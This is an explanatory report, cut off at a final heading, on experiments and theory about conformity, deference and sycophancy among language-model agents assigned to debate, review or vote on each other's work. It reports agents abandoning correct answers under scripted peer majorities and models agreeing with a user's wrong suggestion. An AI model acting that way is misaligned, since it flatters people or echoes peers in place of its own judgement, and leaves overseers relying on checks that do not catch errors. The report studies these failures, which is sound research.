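# Conformity and deference among language-model agents assigned to check one another

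## What checking agents are meant to do, and how conformity is measured

A language-model agent is a language model that has a role, instructions and often tools, and acts with some autonomy. Developers often assign several agents to the same task so that they can check one another. The agents may debate an answer, one may review another's work, or a panel may vote. These arrangements help only if agents object when they encounter a mistake. A growing number of experiments test whether they do, many using methods adapted from 1950s social psychology.

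In a hypothetical case, four agents have to work out the last day on which a customer can cancel a contract. The customer signed on 3 March and has 30 days from then. One agent answers 2 April, which is correct because March has 31 days. It then reads that the other three answered 3 April, and on its next turn it writes that it had miscounted and that the deadline is 3 April. All four agents now agree on the wrong date, and a reader who sees only their final answers can't tell that one of them was originally right.

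### Debate, review and panel vote

In multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and answer again over one or more rounds. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical version with three copies of one model. Each copy first answers alone. In every later round it receives the question, its own last response and the other two copies' responses, then answers again. The procedure is meant to let agents who start from separate attempts notice one another's mistakes and move towards a better joint answer. But once the agents have read each other's answers, their agreement is hard to interpret. As Batra and colleagues point out, three matching answers may be three pieces of evidence or one decision that spread among the agents.

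A reviewing agent's job is to accept, reject or criticise what another agent has produced. The simplest kind reads the work and returns a score. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses its title term only for reviewers that carry out at least one real check, such as gathering evidence or verifying a particular point, and use the result in their verdict. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) sets out a design for judging software that divides the work among four roles. An examiner lists facts about the code but may not score it, an advocate makes the best case the list supports, a challenger makes the case against, and a separate role gives the verdict. The split responds to a failure in single judges, which weighed both sides in one pass and consistently settled on the favourable reading.

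A panel vote gives the same item to several agents acting as judges and takes the majority answer. If each judge errs only now and then, and on different items from the others, the majority will usually be right. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), however, all nine judges were wrong on the same 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes.

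An agent court is one or more agents that decide disputes or rule violations involving other agents. *Governance by Design* (2026) assigns this task to a judicial institution for agent societies. An agent legislature is a group of agents that proposes, debates and votes on rules binding other agents, as Ruan and Zhang (2026) propose in *AgentCity*. Both depend on members who object, because a member that repeats the prevailing view adds a vote without scrutinizing the decision.

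### Conformity, deference, sycophancy and independence

Conformity means changing an answer to match what other agents say, whether or not they are right. The agent that moved from 2 April to 3 April conformed. It would also have conformed if it had started on 3 April and moved to 2 April, the correct date, because its peers said so.

Deference means giving an answer extra weight because of who gives it, beyond what the evidence supports. An agent would show deference if only one peer answered 3 April, under the label "senior contracts specialist", and the agent switched to that answer when it would have ignored an unlabelled peer. A specialist with a good record does deserve more weight, so an experimenter has to decide how much. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports cases where a model's answer depended more on who was said to hold a belief (human experts, friends or other language models)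 than on the information in the belief.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user or speaker it is answering. In the contract case, the customer might write "I make it 3 April, don't you?" and a sycophantic agent would say yes. Researchers disagree on where sycophancy begins, as *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) notes, and some now separate giving way on substance from social warmth. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) counts a response as sycophantic if the model affirms the user instead of using independent judgment or making a correction it should have made, even if the response contains no factual error. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) applies the term to agents that talk to each other, when one puts harmony ahead of its assigned job, a meaning very close to conformity. This report keeps the terms separate because a model faces different pressure from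 one user it is there to serve than from several peers who supposedly know something.

A model can also yield to a user because it is unsure of its answer. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked a model each question 50 or 100 times before any pushback, to see how much its answers varied. They then had a user suggest a wrong option. On a set of business questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 switched in 14% of cases where it had given the same answer every time, and in 30% of cases where its answers had varied. They count only the first group of switches as sycophancy.

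Agents in a group are independent if one agent's errors do not make another's more likely. A group can lack independence before its agents communicate. If the three peers in the contract case are copies of one model that treats March as a 30-day month, their agreement is the same mistake made three times. A group can also lose independence through communication, as happened when the fourth agent read the others' answers and dropped its own. Having agents answer separately prevents only the second problem. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, where five copies of GPT-4o (an OpenAI model from 2024) answered 4,900 exam questions without seeing each other's answers. The copies disagreed on only 1,048 questions. A majority vote of all five was right 76.2% of the time, only slightly more often than a single copy, which was right 75.1% of the time.

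### What Asch and his successors found in people

Most tests of conformity in agents derive from one experiment, described in Asch's *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955). A student sat with six to eight others, and each person said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. People who did the task alone erred less than 1% of the time. In the experiment, the rest of the group was working for the experimenter, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer. The 123 real subjects went along with the error in 36.8% of those trials. About a quarter of them never did, and a few did nearly every time.

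Subjects erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two, and 31.8% against three. Beyond three the rate levelled off, even with fifteen opponents. Unanimity mattered far more than the number of opponents. When one other person gave the right answer, subjects' errors fell to a quarter of their former level. Errors also dropped, to 9%, when the lone dissenter chose a line even more wrong than the majority's. When a partner who had answered correctly for six trials joined the majority, errors rose abruptly to about the level among people who had faced a united group throughout. Errors rose less sharply when the partner instead left the room, claiming to have an appointment, so some of the protection lasted after the partner had gone.

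These results have held up fairly well. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in Bern with 210 people and found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when they paid participants for right answers. They also cite a meta-analysis of 44 close replications with an average error rate of 25%. *Manufacturing Pessimism* objects that retellings emphasize conformity, although roughly two thirds of the answers under pressure were independent.

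Asch interviewed the people who had yielded and found that some had concluded that they were wrong and the group right, while others had not wanted to spoil the experimenter's results. In the same year, Deutsch and Gerard named these two motives in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. Informational influence is accepting what another person says as evidence about reality. Normative influence is conforming to what others expect, which a person can do while privately believing something else.

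Deutsch and Gerard kept the line-judging task but varied the social pressure. The 101 students, in conditions of about 11 to 15 each, faced 24 judgments on which the others gave wrong answers. Students averaged 7.1 errors in the group's direction when they sat face to face with the others, and 5.9 when they sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons. People judging alone made well under one error each, so Deutsch and Gerard concluded that students still treated the others' answers as evidence when there was little pressure to conform. Errors more than doubled to 12.5 when students behind the partitions were told they were a team competing for theatre tickets. When students first wrote their own judgment on a signed sheet that they would hand in, errors fell to 2.5 face to face and 1.4 behind partitions. Deutsch and Gerard warned that unless members voice their own judgments, "group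 consensus is likely to be an empty achievement".

The distinction may not carry over to language models. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, hold that social pressure has no meaningful analogue in these models. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, looked for one by having six models vote on matters with no right answer, such as whether to display an apple or a banana, after being told that peers preferred the other option. Four of the six followed the peers more often when the prompt described the vote as named instead of anonymous, and five did so when it added that the vote would affect later evaluation. Describing an audience therefore changes votes, much as normative influence would predict, but this does not show that a model wants approval.

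On the informational reading, an agent treats its peers' answers as evidence, which is sensible when each peer has worked the problem out separately. But the agent in the contract case may simply have mistaken one shared error for three independent judgments.

### Harmful and beneficial revision

Because yielding can be right, a useful measurement has to follow what happens to correct and incorrect answers separately. A harmful revision is a change from a right answer to a wrong one, and its rate is the share of initially right answers that end up wrong. A beneficial revision is a change from a wrong answer to a right one, and its rate is the share of initially wrong answers that end up right. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, write the two as conditional probabilities:

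harmful revision rate = P(final answer wrong | first answer right)

beneficial revision rate = P(final answer right | first answer wrong)

Other researchers measure much the same things under different names. When the peers are misleading, the "conformity rate" in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) is a harmful revision rate. The paper's "independence rate" is the share of initially right answers that stay right whether the peers' earlier record was good or bad, so it measures how steady one agent is, not whether a group's errors are linked. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) keeps only the factual questions that a model first answered correctly, so it tests cleanly for harm but cannot show corrections. Guo and colleagues deliberately calculate their switch rate without regard to whether the first answer was right.

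A model asked the same thing twice may answer differently, so measures of conformity also have to allow for chance. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou ask a model to choose a word for a blank 100 times on its own and 100 times after seeing a list of participants who all chose its less favoured word. They measure conformity as the rise in that word's share. Hao and colleagues ask each agent to reconsider with no peers in view. This alone changed about 37% of answers, and they look for conformity only in the cases where the answer did not change. That left 3,277 cases, all on questions where the five copies had disagreed. The table shows what happened when the agents in those cases saw their peers' answers without any reasoning.

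| First answer | Cases | Took a peer's answer, ended right | Took a peer's answer, ended wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1,466 | not possible | 295 (20.1%) |
| Wrong | 1,811 | 349 (19.3%) | 316 (17.4%) |
| All | 3,277 | 349 | 611 |

Agents changed their answers 960 times, in 29% of cases. This count measures how readily they changed their answers, but not whether the changes helped. Of the changes, 349 corrected a wrong answer, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. There were more corrections than new errors, but more agents had started wrong than right, so there were more answers to correct. The rates were almost equal, with peers leading agents to abandon about one in five right answers and correct about one in five wrong ones.

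For 891 of the 1,811 agents that started wrong, no peer had the right answer, so copying could not have helped them. Among the remaining 920, the 349 corrections are 38%, well above the 20% rate of harm. Hao and colleagues find a gap in the same direction after also matching cases by how many peers shared the agent's first answer. I would therefore read any beneficial revision rate alongside the peers' answers.

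Comparing models by raw counts misleads in the same way. Qu and colleagues showed small open models the answers of six scripted peers, three of whom gave the right answer while the other three each gave a different wrong one. Mistral-7B changed its answer nearly twice as often as Qwen2.5-7B (59.6% of cases against 31.6%), but the conditional rates show that the two models behaved quite differently. Qwen gave up 4.1% of its right answers and corrected 55.6% of its wrong ones, while Mistral gave up 51.7% and corrected 24.4%.

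## Why agreement can make a group less accurate: the theory

People usually assign several agents to one question because a group can outvote its members' mistakes. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved a version of this in 1785. His jury theorem covers groups that choose by majority between two options, one of them correct. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists its assumptions: all voters are equally competent, each is more likely to be right than wrong, each picks exactly one option, and each decides independently of the others and of any outside influence. If these all hold, a larger odd-numbered group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows. When agents conform, they no longer decide independently, so the theorem does not apply.

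### What copying costs

Suppose five independent agents each answer correctly 70% of the time. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are right:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

The group is therefore right 83.7% of the time. Now suppose that in half of all cases the other four agents copy whoever answers first. In those cases only one agent has worked the problem out, so the group is right 70% of the time, and its overall accuracy falls to about 76.8%. Three independent agents would do slightly better, at 78.4%. Adding more agents who copy in half of all cases can't raise the group's accuracy above 85%, while seven independent agents reach 87.4%.

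Copying does more damage when the agents' job is to catch errors. Suppose three reviewers each catch 60% of errors, and one objection is enough to stop the work. If they are independent, all three miss 6.4% of errors (0.4³). If two of them always follow the first, the group misses 40% of errors.

For agents that share errors without reading one another, *Odds Law* (2026) gives the number of independent votes that *n* correlated votes are worth as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)γ), where γ is the correlation between any two voters. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten. *Odds Law* also proves that the majority of a large group still converges on the right answer if the shared influence never pushes the voters' accuracy below one half. The lasting harm comes from questions on which it pushes accuracy below that level. Five independent agents who are each right 40% of the time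 on some type of question have a correct majority only 31.7% of the time, and adding agents makes this worse. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the best single judge beat the panel of nine because the weaker judges' redundant votes diluted its judgment.

### Information cascades

An agent can have good reasons to copy others. Two papers from 1992 show how a group of perfectly rational people can end up ignoring most of what its members know.

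*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) considers people who choose in turn between two options, A and B, that are equally likely to be better. Each person has a private clue and can see earlier people's choices but not their clues. Suppose each clue is right 70% of the time.

The first person follows their own clue and, say, chooses A. The second person can work out that the first clue favoured A. If the second clue also favours A, they choose A. If it favours B, the two clues cancel out and they toss a coin. Suppose the second person also chooses A and the third person's clue favours B. The third clue cancels the first, but the second person's choice is still some evidence for A, because it came from either a clue for A or a coin toss. This makes A the better option with a probability of about 57%, so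 the third person should choose A, against their own clue.

The fourth person knows that the third would have chosen A whatever their clue was, so the third choice contains no information. The fourth person is therefore in the same position as the third and also chooses A, as does everyone after them. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an informational cascade. Once it starts, the group stops learning, because people's choices no longer reveal their clues. The chance that ten people choose without starting a cascade is below 0.1%. With clues that are right 70% of the time, about 25% of cascades settle on the worse option, however many people follow. If the same people had voted on their own clues, a large group would almost always have been right.

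*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives an example with 100 people choosing between two restaurants. Before anyone receives a private signal, restaurant A is slightly more likely to be the better one (51% to 49%). Then 99 people receive signals that favour B. The one person whose signal favours A happens to choose first and goes to A. The second person's signal cancels out the information in that choice, so they rely on the prior odds and also go to A. Everyone else does the same, although the signals together make it almost certain that B is better. If the second person had followed their own signal, the third would have chosen B, and so would everyone after. Banerjee calls this harm to later choosers a herd externality. A group can be better off if some members may use only their own information. Before they know their places in the queue, members might all agree to keep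 the first few from seeing any earlier choices.

These models describe reviewers who work in turn and see earlier verdicts, so they fit the usual multi-agent debate less well. In those debates, all the agents answer before reading anyone else's answer, so their first answers are separate evidence. Agents also usually see each other's reasoning as well as their conclusions. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare their model with one in which people can see earlier clues. In that version, a long enough run of contrary clues changes what people choose. Written reasoning helps in this way only if it reports what the agent found for itself, since a justification for a copied answer adds no evidence.

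Accuracy also depends on who goes first. If the person with the most accurate clue does, everyone else copies their choice. If the others are all equally accurate, everyone from the third person on does better when the first person is slightly less accurate than the rest, because the second person then uses their own clue. A pipeline that puts its strongest model first may therefore get less from its other reviewers. Cascades are easy to break because they rest on little evidence. A public clue slightly weaker than one person's private clue can make people use their own information again.

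### Debate without a direction

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, ask whether agents become more accurate when they answer simultaneously and then read one another's answers. They model an agent's belief as a tally with a positive number for each possible answer. An agent with 7 for the right answer and 3 for a wrong one gives the right answer 70% of the time. The agent first draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with the tally as its parameters, then draws its answer from those probabilities. After each round, it adds one to its tally for each answer it has read, including its own.

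Suppose five identical agents start with this tally and all read each other. On average 3.5 of the five answers are right, which brings the expected tally to 10.5 against 4.5. That is still 70%. If all five answers happen to be right, each agent's belief in the right answer rises to 80%, and if only two are right it falls to 60%. Any one debate can therefore go either way, but the average does not move:

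E[*p*ₜ | beliefs at *t* − 1] = *p*ₜ₋₁

Here *p*ₜ is the agent's belief in the right answer after round *t*. A quantity that behaves like this is called a martingale. The result holds only if the agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads, itself included. This condition is met when identical agents all read one another. It can fail when each agent reads only its neighbours in a ring, or when the agents differ, but that failure alone does not make debate useful. If different agents all read one another and their tallies are equal in size, the group's overall belief is still a martingale.

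Debate can make the group's vote less accurate even when each agent is still right 70% of the time. Before the debate, the five agents answer independently and their majority is right 83.7% of the time. After one round, they have all updated on the same five answers, so they tend to be right or wrong together, and a new vote is right 82.6% of the time. If the agents start with weaker beliefs in the same proportion, 0.7 against 0.3, the new vote is right only 78.0% of the time.

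Choi and colleagues tested five agents on seven benchmarks, including tests of arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, logic and common sense. The table gives average accuracy for two small open models when every agent reads every other agent's output.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
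| Majority vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Voting scored higher than debate on average for both models, but Qwen's gap came entirely from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, both methods scored about 73%. Voting and debate also scored within about a point of each other in a test with three GPT-4 agents on four benchmarks. Debate did better than voting on some tasks, such as medical questions when the agents had different professional roles.

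Earlier researchers had found that debate beat voting. Choi and colleagues trace part of the disagreement with their own results to how the software extracts final answers from responses. With an earlier extraction method, debate scored 75.3% on school mathematics and voting scored 67.0%. When they told the agents to put their final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting scored 94.0%.

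The measured accuracy of individual agents is less flat across rounds than the theory implies. On logic questions, Qwen agents fell from 49.4% in the first listed round to 40.5% in the fifth. On arithmetic they stayed near 50% throughout, but a single Qwen agent working alone scored 81%. This suggests that reading peers' answers did most of its harm at the first exchange, which the steady scores afterwards don't show. A model in which each peer's answer adds one to a tally doesn't explain such a drop.

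Choi and colleagues then changed the rules to give correct answers more influence. In an idealised version, an agent that gave the right answer kept it for good. This raised Qwen's average after five rounds from 70.8% to 82.9%, but it requires knowing the right answer. Two practical versions used the majority answer in place of the right one. In one, an agent kept its answer if it matched the majority, and in the other, it adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. With two rounds, both raised the average from 73.3% to about 76.3%, slightly below the 76.9% for voting without debate, so they mostly preserved the accuracy of the first vote.

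Later papers identify other ways for debate to move agents towards the right answer. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that expected accuracy rises if agents weight answers by confidence and more confident answers are more likely to be right. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), accuracy rises through an agent's own critique of the debate, provided that training has made this critique tend towards the truth. This ability seems to vary by model. *When Debate Helps* (2026) reports that debate improved little on voting with Qwen2.5-3B, much as the martingale predicts, but made persistent gains with the newer Qwen3-4B. The experiments in *Debate or Vote* used models that were already old by late 2026, so they are weaker evidence about current agents than its theory is about agents that only count answers.

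### Echo chambers among similar models

In the tally model, an agent counts answers. *Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) instead assumes that an agent infers the idea underlying a question (a "latent concept") and answers on that basis. Each peer response then multiplies the weight of every candidate concept by how likely that response would be if the concept were the right one. Suppose an agent favours concept A over B by three to one, and every response it reads is twice as likely under B as under A. After two responses it slightly favours B, and after five it favours B by more than ten to one.

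Agreement can make a group less accurate when its members share a blind spot, as in the contract case. Estornell and Liu prove three results about such groups. As the number of identical agents grows, the chance that another round of debate changes the group's most likely concept falls to zero. As the number of similar responses grows, they outweigh both the dissenting responses and the question. And the more agents share a misconception, the lower the group's expected accuracy at the end of the debate.

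Estornell and Liu gave a model 11 responses, some of which they had steered towards a randomly chosen answer. The more responses gave that answer, the more often the model repeated it. This shows that models follow majorities, but not whether doing so makes them less accurate, because the chosen answer could be right or wrong. In their main experiments, six copies of one model usually scored higher after debating than a single copy did, and GPT-3.5's arithmetic score rose from 53% to 88%. Estornell and Liu did not compare debate with a simple vote, so some of this gain may come from having six attempts.

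The first two theorems describe what happens as numbers grow without limit, so little can be inferred from them about a debate among three agents. Much also depends on the assumption that, once an agent has settled on a concept, its answer no longer depends on the question or on what its peers wrote. The framework can also lead to the opposite prediction. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues, who also treat debate as inference about concepts. They show that if one response in a round strongly fits the true concept, expected accuracy in the next round is higher than it would be without that response. Under further conditions, debate can be more accurate than the initial vote. The disagreement is over whether agents can recognise a good answer that only one of them has given, or mainly respond to how many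 gave each answer.

### Lock-in, randomness and diversity

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, borrows a model that physicists use for magnets, in which each particle tends to line up with its neighbours while heat disturbs them. Here the particles are agents choosing between two options, and the heat is sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The group's average opinion *m* runs from −1 (everyone chooses one option) to +1 (everyone chooses the other). Leaving out random fluctuations, it changes from round to round as follows:

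*m*(*t* + 1) = tanh[(λ*z* *m*(*t*) + *b*) / *T*]

Here λ is the strength of conformity, *z* is the number of peers each agent reads, *b* is the agents' own lean towards one option and *T* is the temperature. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1. The group's behaviour changes when λ*z*/*T* passes about 1. Suppose the agents have no lean of their own but happen to split 55 to 45. If λ*z*/*T* is 2, the split grows to about 93 to 7 within four rounds. If it is 0.5, the group is back to almost 50 to 50 after two. More conformity, more peers or less randomness all make lock-in more likely. A larger group is more likely to lock in under this model, whereas Condorcet's theorem treats it as safer. With the three to ten agents of a typical debate, the change around the threshold is gradual. Differences in how agents respond to the same majority make it more gradual still.

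Okawa tested 11 models on two tasks with no right answer: choosing between the letters O and I, and assigning jobs to a man or a woman. At low temperature, slight preferences grew into near-unanimous agreement within a few rounds. The same pattern appeared on more realistic tasks. Ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents choosing share portfolios at low temperature settled within one or two rounds on ones concentrated in US companies. When copies of GPT-3.5 judged answers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they came to favour GPT-3.5's, and low temperature reduced their agreement with human judges. Groups whose agents ran at a mix of high temperatures were less biased and performed better than groups with a single temperature.

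Some of this agreement may not be conformity. When Okawa estimated λ from the debates, it was positive for Llama, DeepSeek and the base Qwen model but negative for the GPT models, meaning they tended to move away from their peers. Yet GPT-4.1 Nano also reached near-unanimity at low temperature. The equation allows for this even when λ is zero, because at low temperature identical agents with the same small lean nearly always pick the same option. Their agreement then reflects a bias they shared before reading anything. The tasks with no right answer also leave out any pull towards the truth, so they show how a group locks in on an answer but not how often that answer is wrong.

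## Experiments with scripted majorities

The simplest way to measure how strongly an agent responds to its peers is to script all the peers' answers in advance, as Asch did in his experiment. The experimenter asks a model a question with a known answer, then asks it again with a list of answers that other participants supposedly gave.

The experimenter decides how many peers there are, whether they are right and how they phrase their answers, and can change one of these at a time. The model's first answer, given before it sees the peers' answers, shows whether a later change corrects an error or creates one. Scripted peers are less realistic, because they usually state an answer without reasons and never reply to an objection or change their minds. In some versions of the test, the model can see its first answer when it answers again, so giving in means contradicting itself.

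### Trust, doubt and model size

Weng and colleagues tested 11 models on 3,299 multiple-choice questions, most of which require several steps of reasoning. Nine were open models with between 7 and 405 billion parameters (the learned numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size), and the other two were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Each model answered under five protocols:

- Raw: the model answers alone.
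- Correct guidance: six peers give the right answer before the model answers.
- Wrong guidance: six peers all give the same wrong answer first.
- Trust: the peers answer several earlier questions correctly, then all give the same wrong answer to the last one.
- Doubt: the peers answer several earlier questions wrongly, then all give the right answer to the last one.

The table shows results for three families of open models. The first column of figures is a beneficial revision rate and the other three are harmful revision rates, all measured against the model's answers under the raw protocol.

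| Model | Wrong answers corrected, correct guidance | Right answers lost, wrong guidance | Right answers lost, trust | Right answers lost, doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 98.7% | 95.3% | 79.4% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2-72B | 56.1% | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 70.9% | 61.1% | 54.6% | 70.7% |
| Llama3-70B | 35.9% | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 32.3% | 35.3% | 31.5% | 91.2% |
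| Llama3.1-70B | 12.0% | 9.2% | 15.6% | 73.5% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 29.0% | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |

Some models were much easier to mislead when their peers had been right before. Llama3-70B abandoned 14.7% of its correct answers when the wrong peers had no history with it, and 44.4% when they had answered earlier questions correctly. The model wasn't told which earlier answers were correct, so it had to judge the peers' record itself. Giving weight to that record is reasonable, but it can also lead a model to accept a reliable peer's first serious mistake.

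The doubt results are odder because the peers answer the last question correctly, so a model that starts right and ends wrong has moved away from both its own answer and theirs. Weng and colleagues count these cases in their conformity rate, although the model isn't matching anyone. They attribute the change to distrust created by the earlier rounds, but the model may instead have continued a pattern of wrong answers in the transcript.

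Weng and colleagues conclude that larger models are more independent. The share of right answers that survived both the trust and doubt protocols rose from 19.6% in Qwen2-7B to 57.6% in Qwen2-72B, the highest of all 11 models. Within each family, the larger models also lost far fewer right answers under wrong guidance, but they usually accepted fewer corrections too. This is partly expected, since the questions that a larger model gets wrong are probably harder. Still, a model that resists wrong guidance isn't necessarily good at judging when to change its answer.

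Later evidence doesn't support size as a general guide to how well a model resists conformity. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open models from 19 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. When four scripted peers agreed on a wrong answer, models reversed between 1.8% and 83.7% of their right answers on general exam questions. The reversal rate had almost no correlation with the number of parameters a model uses at a time (0.01), but it fell as accuracy rose (−0.64). Size may help within a family mainly because the larger models are more accurate.

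### How many peers, and how sure the model is

Models usually yield more often when more peers disagree with them. Hussain and Nielbo found that one wrong peer reversed 11.2% of right answers on general exam questions and four reversed 22.8%. The rate rose from 36.5% to 54.8% on hard science questions and from 42.5% to 71.0% on short factual questions without answer options. On each set, at least 84% of the abandoned answers changed to the one the peers had named, so the peers were drawing models to a particular answer, not just making them doubt their own. Zhu and colleagues, working with small models from 2024, also saw conformity rise as they added participants, but adding more made little difference when the participants gave a random mixture of wrong answers.

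A dissenter helps models less than it helped Asch's subjects, whose errors fell by three quarters. When Hussain and Nielbo had one of the four peers give the right answer, the share of reversed answers fell from 22.8% to 15.3% on the exam questions and from 54.8% to 46.0% on the science questions. In one test by Weng and colleagues, a single dissenter raised the error rate of Qwen2-72B from 30.0% to 39.9%.

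The evidence is mixed on whether a confident tone makes peers more persuasive. Zhu and colleagues found that confident phrases such as "Sure thing it's Kings" consistently persuaded models more than neutral phrases did. Hesitant phrases lowered conformity in two of their four models and raised it in the others. Hussain and Nielbo found that peers who declared they were "absolutely certain" were less persuasive than peers who made a plain statement, in at least 21 of 23 models on every set of questions. The two experiments used different wording and models, and an emphatic declaration may read as less natural than casual confidence.

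A model's own uncertainty is a better predictor of conformity. Zhu and colleagues compared questions on which a model never yielded, however many participants disagreed with it, with questions on which it yielded at least once. When answering alone, models had given their answers a higher probability on the questions where they never yielded. Llama-3-8B also conformed more in exam subjects where it was less accurate, and the correlation between accuracy and conformity was −0.78 across 57 subjects. Hussain and Nielbo found a correlation of −0.92 across the same subjects when they averaged the results over all their models.

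Lucky guesses explain some of this. A model that guesses at random on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, and it loses little by switching. Hussain and Nielbo estimate that guesses make up about 12% of right answers on the exam questions and up to 57% on the science questions. They therefore looked separately at answers that a model had kept when one peer contradicted it, which were probably not guesses. Four wrong peers still reversed 14.7% of these on the exam questions and 34.4% on the science questions.

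Guo and colleagues measured uncertainty most directly, by questioning models repeatedly, though the pressure in their tests came from a user and not from peers. On economics questions, their seven models switched to the user's wrong suggestion in an average of 10.1% of cases when they had given the same answer every time, and 37.6% when their answers had varied. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rates were 7.0% and 77.2%. On medical diagnosis the gap was smaller, 29.0% against 39.6%, so models often abandoned even answers they had given every time. They also switched more often when they had already found the suggested option plausible.

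An agent should give its peers more weight when it doesn't know the answer. But if all the agents are copies of one model, they are likely to be unsure about the same questions, and none of them is well placed to resist the others' mistakes on those questions.

### Wrong peers against right peers

Qu and colleagues designed their experiment to compare the harm and benefit of peer influence under the same conditions. They gave 2,500 questions from seven sets of reasoning, science and general-knowledge problems to four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered and rated its confidence, then read short messages from six named peers and answered again. Its first answer stayed in the conversation throughout. The peers all gave the right answer, all gave the same wrong answer, or split, with three giving the right answer and three giving different wrong ones. The split group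 served as the baseline.

| Model | Right answers lost, split peers | Right answers lost, six wrong peers | Wrong answers corrected, split peers | Wrong answers corrected, six right peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

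Six peers giving wrong answers raised the harmful revision rate by 47 points, from 15.6% to 62.9%, while six peers giving correct answers raised the beneficial revision rate by only 19 points, from 32.7% to 51.5%. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct.

The averages combine very different models. Qwen2.5-7B adopted almost anything that six peers agreed on, right or wrong, while Gemma-2-9B hardly changed its answers in either case, so as reviewers Qwen would pass on its peers' errors and Gemma would ignore their corrections.

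Wrong peers also changed answers that were already wrong, an effect that neither rate measures. Of the answers that were wrong at first, 56.8% changed to the wrong answer that all six peers gave. A group whose members made different mistakes would end up making the same one, which a later vote or a reader looking for disagreement would be less likely to catch.

Qu and colleagues give two reasons for caution about the gap between harm and benefit. First, they can measure harm only on questions that a model initially got right and benefit only on questions that it initially got wrong, and the second group is probably harder. Second, the peers gave answers without reasons. A wrong answer alone may be enough to make a model doubt itself, while a right answer alone may not help it solve a problem it has already failed.

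Sharing reasons would not necessarily lead agents to the truth, though. Hao and colleagues used 500 cases built from questions on which GPT-4o had shown signs of abandoning right answers after reading its peers' reasoning, and presented the same wrong answer in different ways. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer in 64.4% of cases when it was presented alone, 78.2% when it came with text that did nothing to solve the problem, and 87.0% when it came with a mistaken argument specific to the question. These rates are high partly because of how the researchers chose the cases, but the increase suggests that tests with bare answers understate how persuasive a wrong peer can be.

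Whether models seem easier to mislead than to correct also depends on the baseline. In the split group, the right answer has three votes and no wrong answer has more than one. Harm therefore starts low and correction starts high, which leaves harm more room to rise than correction when the group agrees. Hussain and Nielbo instead compared models with their own solitary answers, and found them easier to correct than to mislead. On the exam questions, models adopted a unanimous wrong answer in 22.8% of the cases where they had been right, and a unanimous right answer in 59.1% of the cases where they had been wrong. The corresponding figures were 54.8% and 70.0% on the science questions, and 71.0% and 95.1% on the short factual ones.

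Qu and colleagues also gave some peers authority labels such as "team leader" or "research director". Labelling one peer of six had a modest effect. In the split group, it raised harmful revision from 15.6% to 20.6% and lowered beneficial revision from 32.7% to 30.4%. When all six peers agreed, it increased revision toward their answer by two or three percentage points, whether that answer was right or wrong.

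They then varied the number of labelled peers from one to five, with all the labelled peers backing one answer and all the unlabelled peers backing another. As the number of labelled peers rose, models moved towards their answer about 30 points more often when it was right and 28 points more often when it was wrong. Qu and colleagues read this as deference to authority regardless of correctness. But each added label also moved one more peer to the labelled side, and its growth from one against five to five against one could account for much of the rise. The near-equal figures do show that models had little ability to tell which side was right.

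### The same answer with no speaker

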